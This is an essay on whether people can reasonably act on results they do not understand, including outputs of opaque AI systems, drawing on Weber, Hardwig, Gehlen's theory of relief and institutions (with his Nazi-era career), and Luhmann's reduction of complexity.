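# Relying on AI that no one fully understands: Gehlen and Luhmann on relief and the reduction of complexity

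## Relying on results one does not understand

People in modern societies depend every day on machines, medicines, payments and official decisions that they could not explain. In *Science as a Vocation* (1919), the German sociologist Max Weber gave the example of a streetcar passenger. Unless he is a physicist, the passenger has no idea how the car gets into motion, and he does not need to know. He counts on the car to behave as it usually does and plans his journey around that. Later in the twentieth century, the philosopher Arnold Gehlen and the sociologist Niklas Luhmann, also German, gave more general accounts of how people manage to live this way. A newer question is whether those accounts also justify acting on results from artificial intelligence (AI), some of which perhaps nobody understands.

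Weber first used the example in a lecture at the University of Munich in 1917. He compared the people in the hall with members of societies without modern industry, whom he called, in the language of the time, savages. He said they know incomparably more about their tools than the passenger knows about the streetcar, and that they also know how they get their daily food and which institutions help them get it. Weber offered no ethnographic evidence for the comparison, but it needs little, because a hunter has to know how a bow is made to make his own, while a passenger can buy a ticket without knowing anything about electric motors.

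Weber used this example to explain rationalisation, the long process in which science and technology have reshaped how people live and think. Under rationalisation, when people do not understand something they live with, they know, or at least believe, that "if one but wished one could learn it at any time". They do not, in general, know more about the conditions they live under. The passenger assumes that no mysterious force moves the car and that calculation could, in principle, account for all of it. Weber called this the disenchantment of the world. The passenger is therefore at ease both because the car behaves regularly and because he assumes that an explanation exists and that he could learn it if he took the trouble.

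### Epistemic dependence

That assumption is too strong for any single person. In *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), the philosopher John Hardwig listed some of the things he believed without having evidence for them: that smoking causes lung cancer, that his car kept stalling because the carburettor needed rebuilding, that his irregular heartbeat was of a certain medical type. He could imagine what he would have to do to get the evidence for any one of these beliefs, but he could not imagine doing it for all of them, and in some cases he doubted that he could do it at all. Because he had struggled without success to learn first-year calculus, he thought he might never be able to obtain the evidence for relativity physics, however much time he gave it. If Hardwig is right, Weber's "one could learn it" is true of a society as a whole but false of many of its members, often including the person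 who is relying on the answer.

Hardwig considered an expert, A, who has evidence for a claim, and a layperson, B, who has none. B has good reasons to believe that A has good reasons for the claim, for instance because B knows that A has carried out the necessary inquiry. Hardwig argued that B's belief in the claim is then rational, even if B could not have done the inquiry, cannot judge how well A did it and would not understand A's explanation. Otherwise, a very large share of the beliefs in any complex culture would be irrational, and individuals would, oddly, become less rational as their culture came to know more.

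On this account, B's reasons are not evidence for the claim itself. The case for a patient's diagnosis is no stronger after she learns that a cardiologist has studied the trace of her heartbeat. Hardwig added that people may rely on one another in a chain, as when B relies on C, who relies on A, but the chain is sound only if it ends "with someone who possesses the necessary evidence".

The claim that B has no evidence is open to dispute. An expert's word makes a diagnosis more probable for a patient who knew nothing, and many people would call that evidence. Hardwig answered this objection in a footnote. If two experts disagree and B believes one of them only on authority, he argued, B's reasons add no weight against the other expert, and only the first expert's own reasons do. This may not persuade everyone. But most of his argument depends only on the weaker claim that B's reasons, whatever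 one calls them, depend logically on A's, which is hard to deny.

Hardwig concluded that it is sometimes irrational to think for oneself rather than defer to experts, because someone who insisted on thinking everything through alone would end up with cruder and less reliable beliefs. He allowed that B may refuse to defer if B finds signs that the expert is biased, lying or covering for colleagues. When the best experts disagree, B has no rational way to pick a side and must either suspend belief or settle the matter on some other basis.

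Experts depend on one another in the same way. Hardwig's main case is a 1983 article in *Physical Review Letters* with 99 authors. It reported an experiment at the Stanford Linear Accelerator Center on charmed particles, a short-lived kind of subatomic particle. William Bugg, one of the 99, described the work to him. Building the equipment and improving the accelerator took about 50 person-years. Some 50 physicists then spent perhaps another 50 person-years collecting data. For the analysis, the team split into five regional groups, which measured 300,000 interesting events to isolate 47 that involved charm. The group that handled about a third of the data spent about 60 person-years on its share.

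No single person could have done this experiment. According to Bugg, no single university or national laboratory could have done it, and many of the authors would not know how the team had arrived at a given number in the article. All 99 were experimentalists, so none of them could have made the changes to theory that the result might require. Most theorists could not have run the experiment, and neither group knew how to design and build the apparatus.

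Hardwig offered two answers to the question of whether anybody knows what the article reports. Either a person can know something without having the evidence for it, perhaps without fully understanding it, or the community of researchers knows it and no individual member does. The choice matters a good deal to a theory of knowledge but less to someone who wants to use the measurement, because both answers require that each piece of evidence be held by someone.

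Epistemic dependence, in the sense relevant to Gehlen, Luhmann and AI, means believing or acting on something when one does not have the reasons that support it and could not easily check them. Hardwig wrote about belief, but this definition also includes action, because Weber's passenger may have no beliefs about motors and still relies on one.

### Who holds the missing understanding

It matters whether anyone else understands what the user does not. The three situations below have separate names because the case for relying on a result may be good in one and poor in another.

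*Expert understanding.* The user does not understand the result, but someone else does. Weber's streetcar is an example, since a physicist could explain how it moves. Another is a short script that an AI system writes for someone who cannot program, to rename a few thousand photographs by date. Any competent programmer could read the script and explain why it works, or point to the line that would delete the originals. The programmer, like the user, may not understand the AI system that wrote it, but that hardly matters for this purpose, because the reasons for trusting the script are in the script itself.

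*Divided understanding.* Many people each understand part of something that nobody understands as a whole. For example, the specialists in an airliner's engines, wiring and flight software could not do one another's jobs, and the passengers could do none of them. Similarly, a company might have AI systems write a large payroll program and give each of ten engineers one portion to review. Someone would then have read and understood every line, but there could still be a mistake in how two portions fit together, which none of the ten had checked. To guard against such mistakes, the physicists in Hardwig's case had a few of those closest to the data draft the article, and the team then met to argue over the methods of analysis before publishing.

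*Absent understanding.* There is some part that no one understands. The nearest everyday case in Weber's lecture is money. He bet that even if there were economists in the hall, almost every one of them would give a different explanation of how money comes to buy things, and why it sometimes buys more and sometimes less. The example is imperfect, since one of the economists might have been right, but nobody present could have settled the matter. They all kept using money because it had worked before, without relying on an expert to understand it.

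The AI example is less ambiguous. A bank uses a large neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of numbers set during training, to pick out card payments that are probably fraudulent. The engineers know the training procedure and can print out every number, but they generally cannot say why those numbers together led the network to stop a particular payment. Researchers have methods for tracing parts of how the network reached its decision, though seldom all of it.

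This is usually called opacity. A system is opaque to a person who cannot follow how it gets from input to output, and it may be opaque to everyone. The streetcar is opaque only to its passengers, but the bank's network is opaque to the customer, to the clerk who takes the complaint and, for the most part, to the people who built it. Weber's second support no longer holds here, at least for now, because a customer who wanted to learn the explanation could study for years and still find nobody able to teach it.

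Hardwig's chain can still hold at this point, because he requires only that it end with someone who has evidence. He defined evidence loosely, as anything that counts toward establishing the truth of a claim. An engineer who has compared the network's past warnings with the frauds that later came to light has statistical evidence that the next warning is probably right, though she cannot explain why it is right. The cardiologist has both evidence and understanding, so it is easy to overlook that a person can have evidence without understanding.

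### The relief thesis

Arnold Gehlen (1904–1976) was a politically conservative philosopher and sociologist who joined the Nazi Party in 1933 and held university posts both under the regime and after the war. His main books are *Der Mensch* (1940; in English, *Man: His Nature and Place in the World*), *Urmensch und Spätkultur* (1956) and *Die Seele im technischen Zeitalter* (1957; in English, *Man in the Age of Technology*). TU Dresden's page on the collected edition, *Arnold Gehlen Gesamtausgabe*, describes *Der Mensch* as his elementary anthropology and *Urmensch und Spätkultur* as his theory of institutions. In *Anthropologische Forschung*, a collection of his essays and lectures, Gehlen treated human beings as creatures who must act and who are open to all sorts of impressions, including useless and harmful ones. He used the word *Entlastung*, or relief, for the way habits, tools and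 institutions free them from part of the resulting burden.

Niklas Luhmann (1927–1998) trained as a lawyer and worked in public administration before he became professor of sociology at Bielefeld. Gehlen's work influenced him. His short books on trust (1968) and power (1975) came out together in English in 1979, and his larger theoretical works are *Soziale Systeme* (1984) and *Die Gesellschaft der Gesellschaft* (1997). For Luhmann, complexity means that there are more possibilities than a system can realise or respond to, so it has to select among them. He calls this selection the reduction of complexity. The system takes some possibilities into account and leaves out the rest, which makes expectation and action possible. Christian Morgner and Michael King, the editors of Luhmann's *Trust and Power* (2017), note in their introduction that this idea was central to his early writings and became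 less prominent as he turned to communication and observation. An argument based on it therefore draws mainly on his earlier work.

Together, the two accounts suggest that modern people can act on results they do not understand because institutions have reduced complexity for them and for one another. One can call this the relief thesis. The argument has three steps when it is extended to AI.

1. Institutions reduce complexity. A land registry, for example, settles who owns a house, so that nobody else has to go back through a century of deeds.
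2. Others take over the results unexamined. A bank lends money against the house because the registry names the borrower as its owner. It does not repeat the registry's work, and the registry knows nothing about banking.
3. AI results can take the same place. The bank lets an AI system estimate what the house is worth and acts on the figure as it would have acted on a surveyor's.

"Relief thesis" is a working label for a reconstructed claim. Neither Gehlen nor Luhmann stated it in this form, and both died before today's AI existed.

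The reconstruction also uses Luhmann's work for more than he intended. Morgner and King stress that he described how social processes work and tried to keep moral ideas out of his concepts. A description of banks relying on registries does not establish that they are right to do so. That requires an argument like Hardwig's about what makes reliance reasonable, and the argument must take into account what supports each result. If the bank doubts the registry entry, a clerk can fetch the deeds. If it doubts the surveyor, it can ask him why he took a tenth off the price, and he may say that the cellar is damp. If it doubts a figure from a neural network, it can compare the network's earlier estimates with the prices at which those houses sold, but nobody may be able to explain why this house came out lower than the one next door.

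## Gehlen on relief through habits, tools and institutions

Gehlen's argument about relief begins with the human body. In *Der Mensch* he called the human being a *Mängelwesen*, a deficient being, because he found people badly equipped compared with the other higher mammals. They have no coat against the weather and no claws or horns, they are slow to escape from danger, and most animals have sharper senses. Their children need protection for an unusually long time. People also have a "dangerous lack of true instincts", so they are born with little sense of what to eat or where to live. Gehlen concluded that with only their natural gifts, humans living among predators would have died out long ago.

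In *Arnold Gehlen*, Ebnother (2025) traces the idea to the philosopher Johann Gottfried Herder, who answered a Berlin prize question of 1771 on the origin of language. Herder wrote that bees hum and birds sing by nature, while a human child has nothing comparable beyond the newborn's cry. Gehlen wanted to ground this idea in twentieth-century biology.

Gehlen also took from biology the idea that each animal lives in its own environment, which contains only the things its senses and drives respond to. The zoologist Jakob von Uexküll, who developed this idea, gave the example of the tick, which waits for the smell of a mammal's skin and ignores almost everything else. Gehlen argued that people have no such filter. They are "open to the world", a phrase he borrowed from the philosopher Max Scheler, and they receive more impressions than they can use.

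Their drives are just as loose. Petersen and Manstetten (2009) explain in *Beständigkeit im Raum des Sozialen* that, for Gehlen, hunger alone does not make a person do anything in particular. It is a vague feeling of lack until the person thinks of something to do about it, such as taking a piece of cheese from the fridge.

A creature like this has to act to live. Gehlen pointed out that every human society has weapons, fire, prepared food, shelter and some system of cooperation. These make up culture, a "second nature" that does for people what an animal's environment does for it. But acting is also a burden, because someone with so many impressions and so few fixed drives would have to decide everything afresh, many times a day. Gehlen's answer is relief, in which people keep what has worked so that they don't have to decide again next time.

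### Habit, language and tools

In *Die Seele im technischen Zeitalter*, Gehlen (1957) described how a habit forms. A person makes a planned movement, feels whether it succeeds, corrects it and, after enough repetitions, makes it without thinking. He called this loop the action circle. A learner driver attends to the clutch, the mirror and the gear lever one after another, and a year later she changes gear while holding a conversation. Gehlen quoted the physiologist R. Wagner, who said that this frees the cerebral cortex from everyday, trivial matters for rarer demands. Much of the appeal of relief depends on this claim that it frees capacity for higher tasks. Gehlen supported the claim with examples and an argument about physiology, but did not measure what people do with the capacity they gain.

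Language gives relief in a similar way. A speaker hears her own words and corrects them, so speech too is an action circle. Language also lets people deal with things that are not in front of them. A father can warn his daughter about nettles by name without either of them touching one. Ebnother puts this kind of abstraction first among the techniques of relief, ahead of manual skills, habits and rituals.

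The maker of a tool settles part of a decision for its later users. Whoever made the first stone blade needed some idea of cutting in general, and later users benefit from that idea without having to form it themselves. Gehlen called Stone Age tools "stone concepts" for this reason. The blade also limits its users, who adapt their movements to it because it cuts well in some ways and badly in others.

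With practice, people may stop thinking about the original purpose of an activity. Petersen and Manstetten give the example of a kitchen hand who chops meat and vegetables because it needs doing, whether or not he is hungry. Gehlen's own example was a farmer who looks at his fields and says that the work must be done. The need for food explains the purpose of farming, but it isn't what motivates the farmer to work. Habit, Gehlen wrote, can "suspend the question of meaning". People could ask why they do what they do, but they could not live if they asked constantly.

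### From habits to institutions

Gehlen never defined "institution" exactly. He started from habits and added permanence and a value of their own. Petersen and Manstetten illustrate the difference with lunch. Eating a sandwich out of one's hand every day at noon is a habit, whereas a family that sits down at a fixed hour to a laid table has an institution, because its members keep up the form of the meal partly for its own sake. Gehlen thought such forms contribute a great deal to an institution's strength. He attributed much of the authority of judges and doctors to their official dress, even though it doesn't show whether a particular judge is competent.

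In *Moral und Hypermoral* (1969), his late book on ethics, Gehlen wrote that institutions relieve people of "all too many decisions". They also make other people predictable. A buyer who knows what the law and common practice require of a seller does not have to work out the seller's character first. Gehlen spoke of a beneficial certainty about elementary matters, which means people do not have to force a decision of principle at every turn. Luhmann later expressed this idea more abstractly as the reduction of complexity.

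In Gehlen's theory, an institution can outlive its first purpose. People found it for one reason and work in it for others, and its purpose may change over time. He described large firms that had once aimed mainly at profit but now treated it only as a condition to satisfy while they pursued other aims. A firm that no longer makes any profit may carry on with public money because it keeps its workers employed. This capacity to change purpose makes institutions durable, so the fact that people have relied on one for a long time does not establish that it still does what they first relied on it to do.

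It is equally hard to derive a duty from Gehlen's account. He observed that people feel bound by institutions. Someone who leaves a letter unanswered for too long, for example, gets a bad conscience. Petersen and Manstetten object that an ethical theory has to give reasons why a norm binds, and that Gehlen gives none. He explains why people feel guilty when they fail to do what an institution expects, but leaves open whether they should feel guilty.

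### Background fulfilment

When a need is reliably met, it no longer drives what people do. Gehlen called this *Hintergrundserfüllung*, or background fulfilment. A person with a home does not spend the afternoon looking for somewhere to sleep, and a traveller who carries water thinks less about thirst even before she drinks. In his foreword to Gehlen's *Urmensch und Spätkultur* (2016 edition), the sociologist Karl-Siegbert Rehberg gives the example of a child who can count on his mother's affection while she is out of the room.

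The need changes in the process. Gehlen wrote that the chronic side of hunger, "its fear of itself", recedes, and he identified security with this change. This is a large gain for a creature that worries about the future, because someone who is sure of supper can spend the afternoon on a piece of music.

Background fulfilment also gives people less reason to inspect whatever meets a need, because the need no longer drives their action. A household with a well looks at its water every morning, while one with a tap seldom does and may go on drinking for some time after something has gone wrong at the waterworks. Background fulfilment is therefore safe for the household only to the extent that somebody else still treats clean water as a pressing problem.

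### From replacing organs to relieving the brain

Gehlen sorted techniques by what they do for the body. Some replace organs people lack, as weapons replace claws and fire replaces fur. Some strengthen organs people have. A stone in the hand hits harder than a fist, and a microscope or a telephone extends the eye or the ear. Others relieve the body of work, as a wheeled cart does by sparing people from dragging loads. An aeroplane does all three, because it supplies wings, outperforms every bird and spares its passengers the effort of the journey. The order is more logical than chronological, since Gehlen thought that people had strengthened their organs from the beginning, alongside replacing them.

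Over the centuries, metal, concrete and synthetic materials replaced wood and leather, and coal, oil, water power and atomic energy replaced muscle. Gehlen explained this shift away from living things with an idea from the philosopher Henri Bergson, that the human intellect grasps inorganic nature much better than it grasps life. He remarked in passing that physics and engineering are enough to explain how an engine works. His theory thus assumes that technology becomes more intelligible, at least to engineers, as it becomes less organic, a pattern that an opaque neural network does not fit.

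For the later steps Gehlen relied on the engineer Hermann Schmidt, who distinguished three stages:

| Stage | Who or what supplies the physical force | Who or what supplies the mental effort |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | The worker | The worker |
| Machine | The machine | The worker |
| Automaton | The automaton | The automaton |

According to Schmidt, the automaton at the last stage achieves the purpose people have set without any physical or mental contribution from them. Gehlen noticed that the stages move inward, from the limbs to muscular strength and then to the control of action. Engineers were now copying the action circle itself, with its loop of trying and correcting. His simplest example was the water heater, in which a thermometer measures the temperature and switches the current on and off. He thought a self-steering car that relieves the driver was technically conceivable. He also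 repeated a mathematician's claim that electronic calculators solved differential equations better and faster than people and were becoming a source of new mathematical knowledge.

In *So viel Seele war nie*, Thies describes the relief and replacement of the brain as the logical end of this series, with the computer as its high point. Gehlen himself wrote that a control loop and a human action have the same form but fundamentally different elements, and he rejected the conclusion that engineers had now explained life.

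Users can also check a water heater more easily than a calculator. Anyone can feel from the tap water whether the thermostat works. Someone who uses a calculator to solve an equation may have no comparable way to tell a right answer from a wrong one, unless she can substitute it back into the equation or see whether a bridge built with it stands. Gehlen's case for relief is most convincing for habits and simple tools, which people keep or drop according to their own successes and failures.

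### Experience at second hand

Gehlen thought that industrial society brought people losses as well as relief. *Der lange Schatten der Kulturkritik*, a review of his *Die Seele im technischen Zeitalter*, reports that much of the book is about what people had lost, and that it sold 106,000 copies between 1957 and his death in 1976.

Gehlen argued that science, technology and industry had grown together until each depended on the others. In the pharmaceutical industry, he wrote, it makes no sense to ask whether the research, the firm that pays for it or the production and sales organisation comes first. Thies connects this to Gehlen's view that modern government was turning into a kind of technocracy, in which experts had great influence because only they could still see how things worked. For everyone else, life came to depend on distant events they could neither observe clearly nor affect.

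People were left with what Gehlen called "experience at second hand", meaning reported facts that commentators have already filled out with opinions. He claimed that this can produce only opinion, a simplified and typical view of things, because knowledge grows only within the range of a person's own active experience. He did not blame people for relying on opinion, since nobody can take in the facts of the modern world directly and people need opinions to find their way through it.

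The burden that institutions had lifted then returned in another form. Gehlen complained that people lacked stable customs and symbols that they could let guide their behaviour while feeling that they were doing right. They lived instead in "a kind of chronic state of alarm", always checking their surroundings and their own conduct and improvising decisions of principle. He thought that moral feeling, like the senses, was made for things close by, and that confusion followed when a man felt responsible for "the West" rather than for his own town, or for "culture" rather than for his bookcase.

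Gehlen's claim about knowledge goes too far. By his standard, hardly anyone would know that the earth goes round the sun, or what their own blood group is. Hardwig's patient, who believes her cardiologist for good reasons, has more than an opinion. But Gehlen was right that acting on something corrects a person in a way that hearing about it does not. A commuter who relies on a wrong bus timetable finds out the next morning, while someone with a wrong view of a foreign war may keep it for life with little consequence to themselves.

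Gehlen therefore supports the relief thesis only in part. He supplied its first step, but he distrusted much of what people accept from others whose work they never see. He approved most readily of relief that people could feel working, as in a practised manual skill or a settled marriage, and he feared that the abstract institutions of his own time no longer provided it.

### Is the deficient being sound biology?

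Gehlen's claim that humans are deficient beings is not accurate as a description of how they came about. A species that has spread over most of the earth can hardly be deficient in a biological sense. Humans also have specialised organs, including a hand with a precise grip, a foot built for long walks and a very large brain. Thies adds that apes make tools too, and that humans have other special abilities, such as cooperation with a division of labour.

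The order of events is also wrong. Archaeologists have found stone tools more than three million years old, far older than *Homo sapiens*. The ancestors of modern humans already had tools, so there was never a naked and helpless modern human who invented them to make up for his weakness. Weak jaws and teeth may partly result from cutting and cooking food.

In partial defence, Gehlen said in the 1950 edition of *Der Mensch* that "deficient being" expressed only a comparison with animals, was of limited value and was "not a concept of real substance". Ebnother takes this seriously and argues that Gehlen's definition centres on the acting being, not the deficient one. That reading makes the theory more plausible, but if people are deficient only in comparison with animals, it no longer follows that they would be lost without strong institutions.

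The theory of institutions needs only two modest premises, not the stronger claim. The first is that heredity leaves much of human behaviour open, and the second is that attention is limited, so people cannot think through every choice. Both are hard to dispute. Petersen and Manstetten summarise an account that the sociologists Peter Berger and Thomas Luckmann built on roughly this basis. People form habits, which free them from the burden of decision. When two or more people come to expect one another's habits, an institution begins to form. This account does not depend on humans lacking claws, and it introduces mutual expectation near the start, whereas Gehlen brought it in only late. The relief thesis can rest on the same premises.

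### Schelsky's objection

The sociologist Helmut Schelsky was Gehlen's student and then his friend for most of his life. The two read English-language anthropology together after the war, while Gehlen was preparing *Urmensch und Spätkultur*. Rehberg dates a basic disagreement between them to this period. Schelsky found Gehlen's theory of institutions too rigid. Gehlen thought reflection, the habit of stepping back and asking for reasons, mainly dissolves institutions. Schelsky answered that reflection has become permanent in modern societies and that people can build institutions for it. Examples include law, religions, mass media and the culture of discussion in universities.

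A court of appeal, for example, exists to question judgments by fixed rules and within fixed periods. Most people can treat most judgments as settled because anyone with a serious complaint knows where to take it. Criticism in this form adds to relief, since nobody else has to reopen the case.

Schelsky's point can also be read more weakly, though. Petersen and Manstetten report that in a 1970 essay he suggested that critical people mainly want a lasting place for their criticism and care less about changing the institution at once. A company would satisfy that wish by giving its staff a suggestion box and never acting on the suggestions, but such a box is worthless to anyone who has to rely on the company's products. The objection to Gehlen is strong only where criticism can change results, as an appeal can overturn a verdict.

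Petersen and Manstetten raise a further doubt, using a case from the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre. Captain Cook's sailors were surprised to learn that Polynesians forbade men and women to eat together. The islanders said that it was taboo but could not explain what that meant. Since the question of meaning was thoroughly suspended, the custom should have been very stable on Gehlen's theory. Yet King Kamehameha II abolished the taboos in Hawaii in 1819 with little effort and no great social upheaval. This counts against the assumption that an institution is safest when nobody can say what it is for, though one case cannot refute a general theory, and the islanders may have had reasons they did not share with sailors. People can safely leave a question unasked for years if someone could still answer it, but if MacIntyre is right, nobody in Hawaii could still explain the taboos.

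### Order, criticism and National Socialism

Gehlen's preference for order has a political history. He joined the Nazi Party on 1 May 1933, aged 29, a few weeks after a new law allowed the government to dismiss Jewish, pacifist and left-wing academics. Klinger (1997), in *Zucht und Leistung*, describes how he rose by filling their posts. On 6 May the Prussian ministry of science appointed him to stand in at Frankfurt for the theologian Paul Tillich, a Social Democrat. In 1934 he received the Leipzig chair of his doctoral supervisor, Hans Driesch, whom the regime had removed. He went on to chairs at Königsberg in 1938 and Vienna in 1940.

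Gehlen was an active member of the Nazi Party. He led a local party cell until 1935 and signed the professors' declaration of loyalty to Hitler. He spent two semesters at Leipzig assessing the political reliability of candidates for academic posts, and until 1940 he reviewed new philosophical books for the office of Alfred Rosenberg, the party's ideologist. In a secret 1938 report, the SS security service praised him as an effective factor in "the political activation of philosophy". He worked in military psychology during the war and returned to teaching in 1947, at Speyer.

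The first edition of *Der Mensch* came out in the middle of this career. In it Gehlen wrote of "highest systems of leadership", above all world views, which were meant to give people a hold amid the chaos of their drives. Rehberg calls this an adaptation to Nazi ideology. Gehlen kept race out of the book's foundations, presenting his anthropology as a general science that came before racial theory and left that theory's problems aside. In the 1950 edition he replaced the systems of leadership with a theory of institutions, drawing on the French jurist Maurice Hauriou's notion that an institution embodies a guiding idea. He admitted that his earlier approach had been too narrow.

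Klinger argues that Gehlen's anthropology was political from the start. Gehlen liked to say that a human being does not simply live but leads his life, and the German verb for "lead", *führen*, is also the root of *Führer*. He called man a being of *Zucht*, which means both discipline and breeding. On Klinger's reading, Gehlen turned every need of a deficient creature into a need for leadership. The wordplay hides a gap in the argument, since someone who has to lead his own life may need self-control but not a leader.

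The two editions are evidence that the theory of relief does not determine a particular politics. Rehberg notes that both rest on the same picture of humans as deficient beings. Gehlen first derived leadership by a world view from that picture, and later the authority of marriage, law and the state. Schelsky, working in the same tradition, allowed for permanent criticism. If the premises allow all of these, choosing among them requires other grounds.

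Part of Gehlen's caution follows from his idea of relief. If everyone reopened every question, nobody would have any relief, so an institution needs long stretches in which most people don't question it. His account of second-hand experience also gives some reason to doubt critics who know an institution only from the newspapers. But he went further and, according to Rehberg, placed the relief that institutions give above every burden they create, and protected institutions against individual interests almost regardless of the consequences. Gehlen wrote that people are "burned and consumed" by their own creations, and he thought this better than being consumed by raw nature. Someone can accept everything he says about habits and limited attention and still reject this judgement about what matters.

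At the end of *Die Seele im technischen Zeitalter*, however, Gehlen wrote that legal institutions keep justice possible even when officials run them out of mindless habit or, for a short time, fraudulently. The fraud will be brief only if somebody is free to notice it and say so.

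## Luhmann on how one part of society uses another's results

Gehlen traced the need for relief to the human body. Luhmann kept the idea of relief but dropped that explanation. Carrigan, in *The humanistic roots of systems theory*, follows the account of this change by the sociologists Hans Joas and Wolfgang Knöbl. On their reading, Gehlen's institutions spare people from repeatedly settling basic questions, and Luhmann's systems do a similar job by reducing an unlimited range of possible actions to a few. At a checkout, for example, a customer can pay, put something back or ask a question. The cashier doesn't have to be ready for much else, and both can think about other things.

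In the first chapter of *Trust* (1968), Luhmann wrote that the world is overwhelmingly complex "for every kind of real system", including rocks, plants and animals. Gehlen had contrasted overburdened human beings with animals that fit their surroundings. In Luhmann's terms, the tick in Uexküll's example has already reduced complexity, and human beings differ from it mainly in knowing that other possibilities exist and that they have to choose. Luhmann's account doesn't depend on human beings lacking claws or instincts, so the biological objections to Gehlen's deficient being don't apply to it.

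Luhmann avoided claims about human nature because, as the editors of his *Trust and Power* explain, he thought sociologists had produced many rival theories, each valid only for readers who shared its author's belief about what people are like. He still relied on a claim about human limits, though. Carrigan quotes an early essay in which Luhmann argued that systems are needed because of "the unalterably meagre extent of the human attention span". This is one of the two modest premises that survive the criticism of Gehlen.

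Luhmann's method, functional analysis, starts from a problem and compares possible solutions. A shop, for example, can prevent theft by serving only people the owner knows, by hiring a guard or by locking the shelves. If an institution matters only as the solution to a problem, the theory doesn't require it to involve people, or anything that understands what it is doing. This makes Luhmann more useful than Gehlen for extending the relief thesis to machines. But two solutions to the same problem may differ in every other respect. Unlike locked shelves, a guard can also give directions and call an ambulance.

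In Gehlen's theory, relief always means that a person has less to do. Luhmann's more abstract version also loses this connection, because a system may reduce complexity for itself while increasing it for somebody else. Anyone who claims that an institution reduces complexity therefore still has to show whose complexity it reduces. For example, a benefits office that accepts applications only online has fewer kinds of paper to handle, but an applicant without a computer has to find one and learn how to use it.

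### Complexity and the need to select

Luhmann begins *Trust* by arguing that someone with no confidence at all in her expectations could not even get out of bed. Anything might happen next, and an abrupt encounter with the full complexity of the world is, he wrote, "beyond human endurance". She could not take precautions either, since even double-locking a door means relying on the lock.

Luhmann wanted a definition of complexity that would fit minds and organisations equally well, so he defined it only by the surplus of possibilities over what a system can realise. He treated overload, which constantly threatens the system's stability, and the problem of selection as two ways of describing this surplus. Selection need not be deliberate. For example, a language uses some sounds and not others, though nobody decided which.

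Arithmetic shows why a system has to select. Among *n* people there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 possible pairs, because each person can pair with *n* − 1 others and multiplying by *n* counts every pair twice. Ten people can form 45 pairs, and a hundred can form 4,950. Suppose everyone has to talk to everyone else for ten minutes, with as many pairs as possible talking at once. Ten people would finish in an hour and a half, but a hundred would need sixteen and a half hours. Each pair may also be in contact or not, so even ten people can have 2⁴⁵, or about 35 trillion, different patterns of contact.

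A company of a hundred people copes by connecting only a few of the possible pairs. If everyone but the head has exactly one superior, there are 99 lines of reporting, or 2 per cent of the possible pairs. In *Unlocking Luhmann*, a glossary of his theory, Baraldi, Corsi and Esposito (2021) call a system complex when it cannot connect all its elements with one another at the same time. They count four relations for two elements and nine for three, or *n*² for *n* elements, which is right if each direction counts separately and each element also has a relation to itself. Whether relations are counted this way or as pairs, their number grows roughly with the square of the number of elements.

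Baraldi and colleagues stress that a system can build up complexity of its own only by reducing complexity. A shipyard can produce a ship with thousands of parts because the welders don't consult the accountants about every seam. If a hundred people all tried to discuss everything with one another, they would have more contacts but wouldn't get the ship built.

The arithmetic proves that a system has to select, but not that it selects well. A company with 99 lines of reporting can still have chosen them badly, for example by making the safety inspector report to the sales manager.

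### Function systems and communication media

Luhmann thought that societies differ in how they divide up this work. Winkler (2013) summarises the three main types in *Cultural techniques for reducing complexity*. Some consist of separate, similar local communities, such as villages. Others consist of ranks, with a nobility or a priesthood at the top. Modern society consists mainly of function systems, each specialised in one problem. Science produces new knowledge, law gives people expectations they can hold on to in a dispute, politics produces binding decisions, and the economy deals with scarcity.

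Each function system sorts what it deals with using a two-valued distinction that Luhmann called a code. Science distinguishes true from untrue, and law distinguishes lawful from unlawful. A court ruling on a contract for an ugly house considers whether the contract is lawful and ignores the ugliness. The code alone doesn't settle any case. Scientists also need theories and methods, and judges need statutes and precedents. The systems consist of communications, not people, so a judge is not a component of the legal system. She takes part in it when she rules on a case, and in the economy when she buys lunch.

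This division leaves open why anyone else should accept a specialist's selection, even an excellent one. Luhmann's theory of communication media tries to explain this. Baraldi and colleagues list three things that can easily go wrong in communication. The other person may not understand it, it may never reach her, or she may understand it and reject it. Language helps with understanding, and writing, print and broadcasting help with reach. Society needs something else to make acceptance more likely, and Luhmann assigned this role to money, power and truth. He developed the idea at length in *Power* (1975), where he treated power as one such medium.

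A communication medium in this sense ties a condition to a motive. A baker gives bread to a stranger on condition that the stranger pays, and accepts the money because he can spend it elsewhere. With power, the motive is to avoid something that neither side wants. In *Trust and Power*, the editors describe how a state turns physical force into a possible future event, which people avoid by keeping the rules. For example, a driver pays a parking fine without meeting a police officer. Truth works through methods that others recognise, so a chemist in Lima can use a melting point measured in Oslo and get on with her own experiment.

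In each case the selection can be passed on. The baker pays the miller with the stranger's money, a local office applies a minister's order, and another laboratory builds on the chemist's result. The people who use it later took no part in the original selection, and most will never learn how it came about.

### A medicine on its way to a patient

Medicine makes a good test, partly because Luhmann wrote little about it. Grasekamp, in *Binäre Codierung und das System der Krankenbehandlung*, counts only three fairly short articles. Suppose a sixty-year-old woman with high blood pressure starts taking a new tablet meant to prevent strokes. She relies in turn on research, an approval, a prescription and a price. The figures that follow are invented.

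The researchers gave the tablet to 5,000 people and a dummy tablet to another 5,000, and followed them for four years. In the first group 150 people had a stroke, and in the second group 200. The researchers had to select one outcome, one period and one kind of patient, excluding, for example, people with kidney disease. They pass on a finding in the medium of truth, that the tablet prevents strokes in patients like these. The finding leaves out what happens after four years or to people with kidney disease, as well as the other explanations and compounds that the team tried and dropped. It also leaves out most of what the numbers mean for one person. Out of 100 such patients, about 96 would have no stroke in those years even without the tablet, three would have one despite taking it, and one would avoid a stroke because of it.

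A regulator then examines the trial and selects between granting and refusing a licence. The law makes this selection binding on people who have never seen the trial. The regulator essentially passes on a yes, together with the permitted use and a leaflet of warnings, but not how close the decision was. A tablet that the regulator's experts approved after months of argument gets the same kind of licence as one they all approved in an afternoon.

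The doctor measures the woman's blood pressure, finds it a little above the threshold and diagnoses an illness. Grasekamp discusses an oddity Luhmann noticed in medicine. In science, the positive value of the code, "true", is also the one people can use to develop technologies. Medicine aims at health, but only illness gives the doctor something to act on. The doctor therefore has to turn a continuous scale of pressures into ill or healthy, then select one drug and one dose. The pharmacist receives a prescription with the drug's name and the dose. It doesn't mention the two other drugs the doctor considered, or that a reading on a calmer day might have fallen below the threshold. Luhmann did not give medicine its own communication medium, because treatment has to change a body and communication alone can't do that. The prescription has authority for the pharmacist because of the law and for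 the patient because of medical knowledge.

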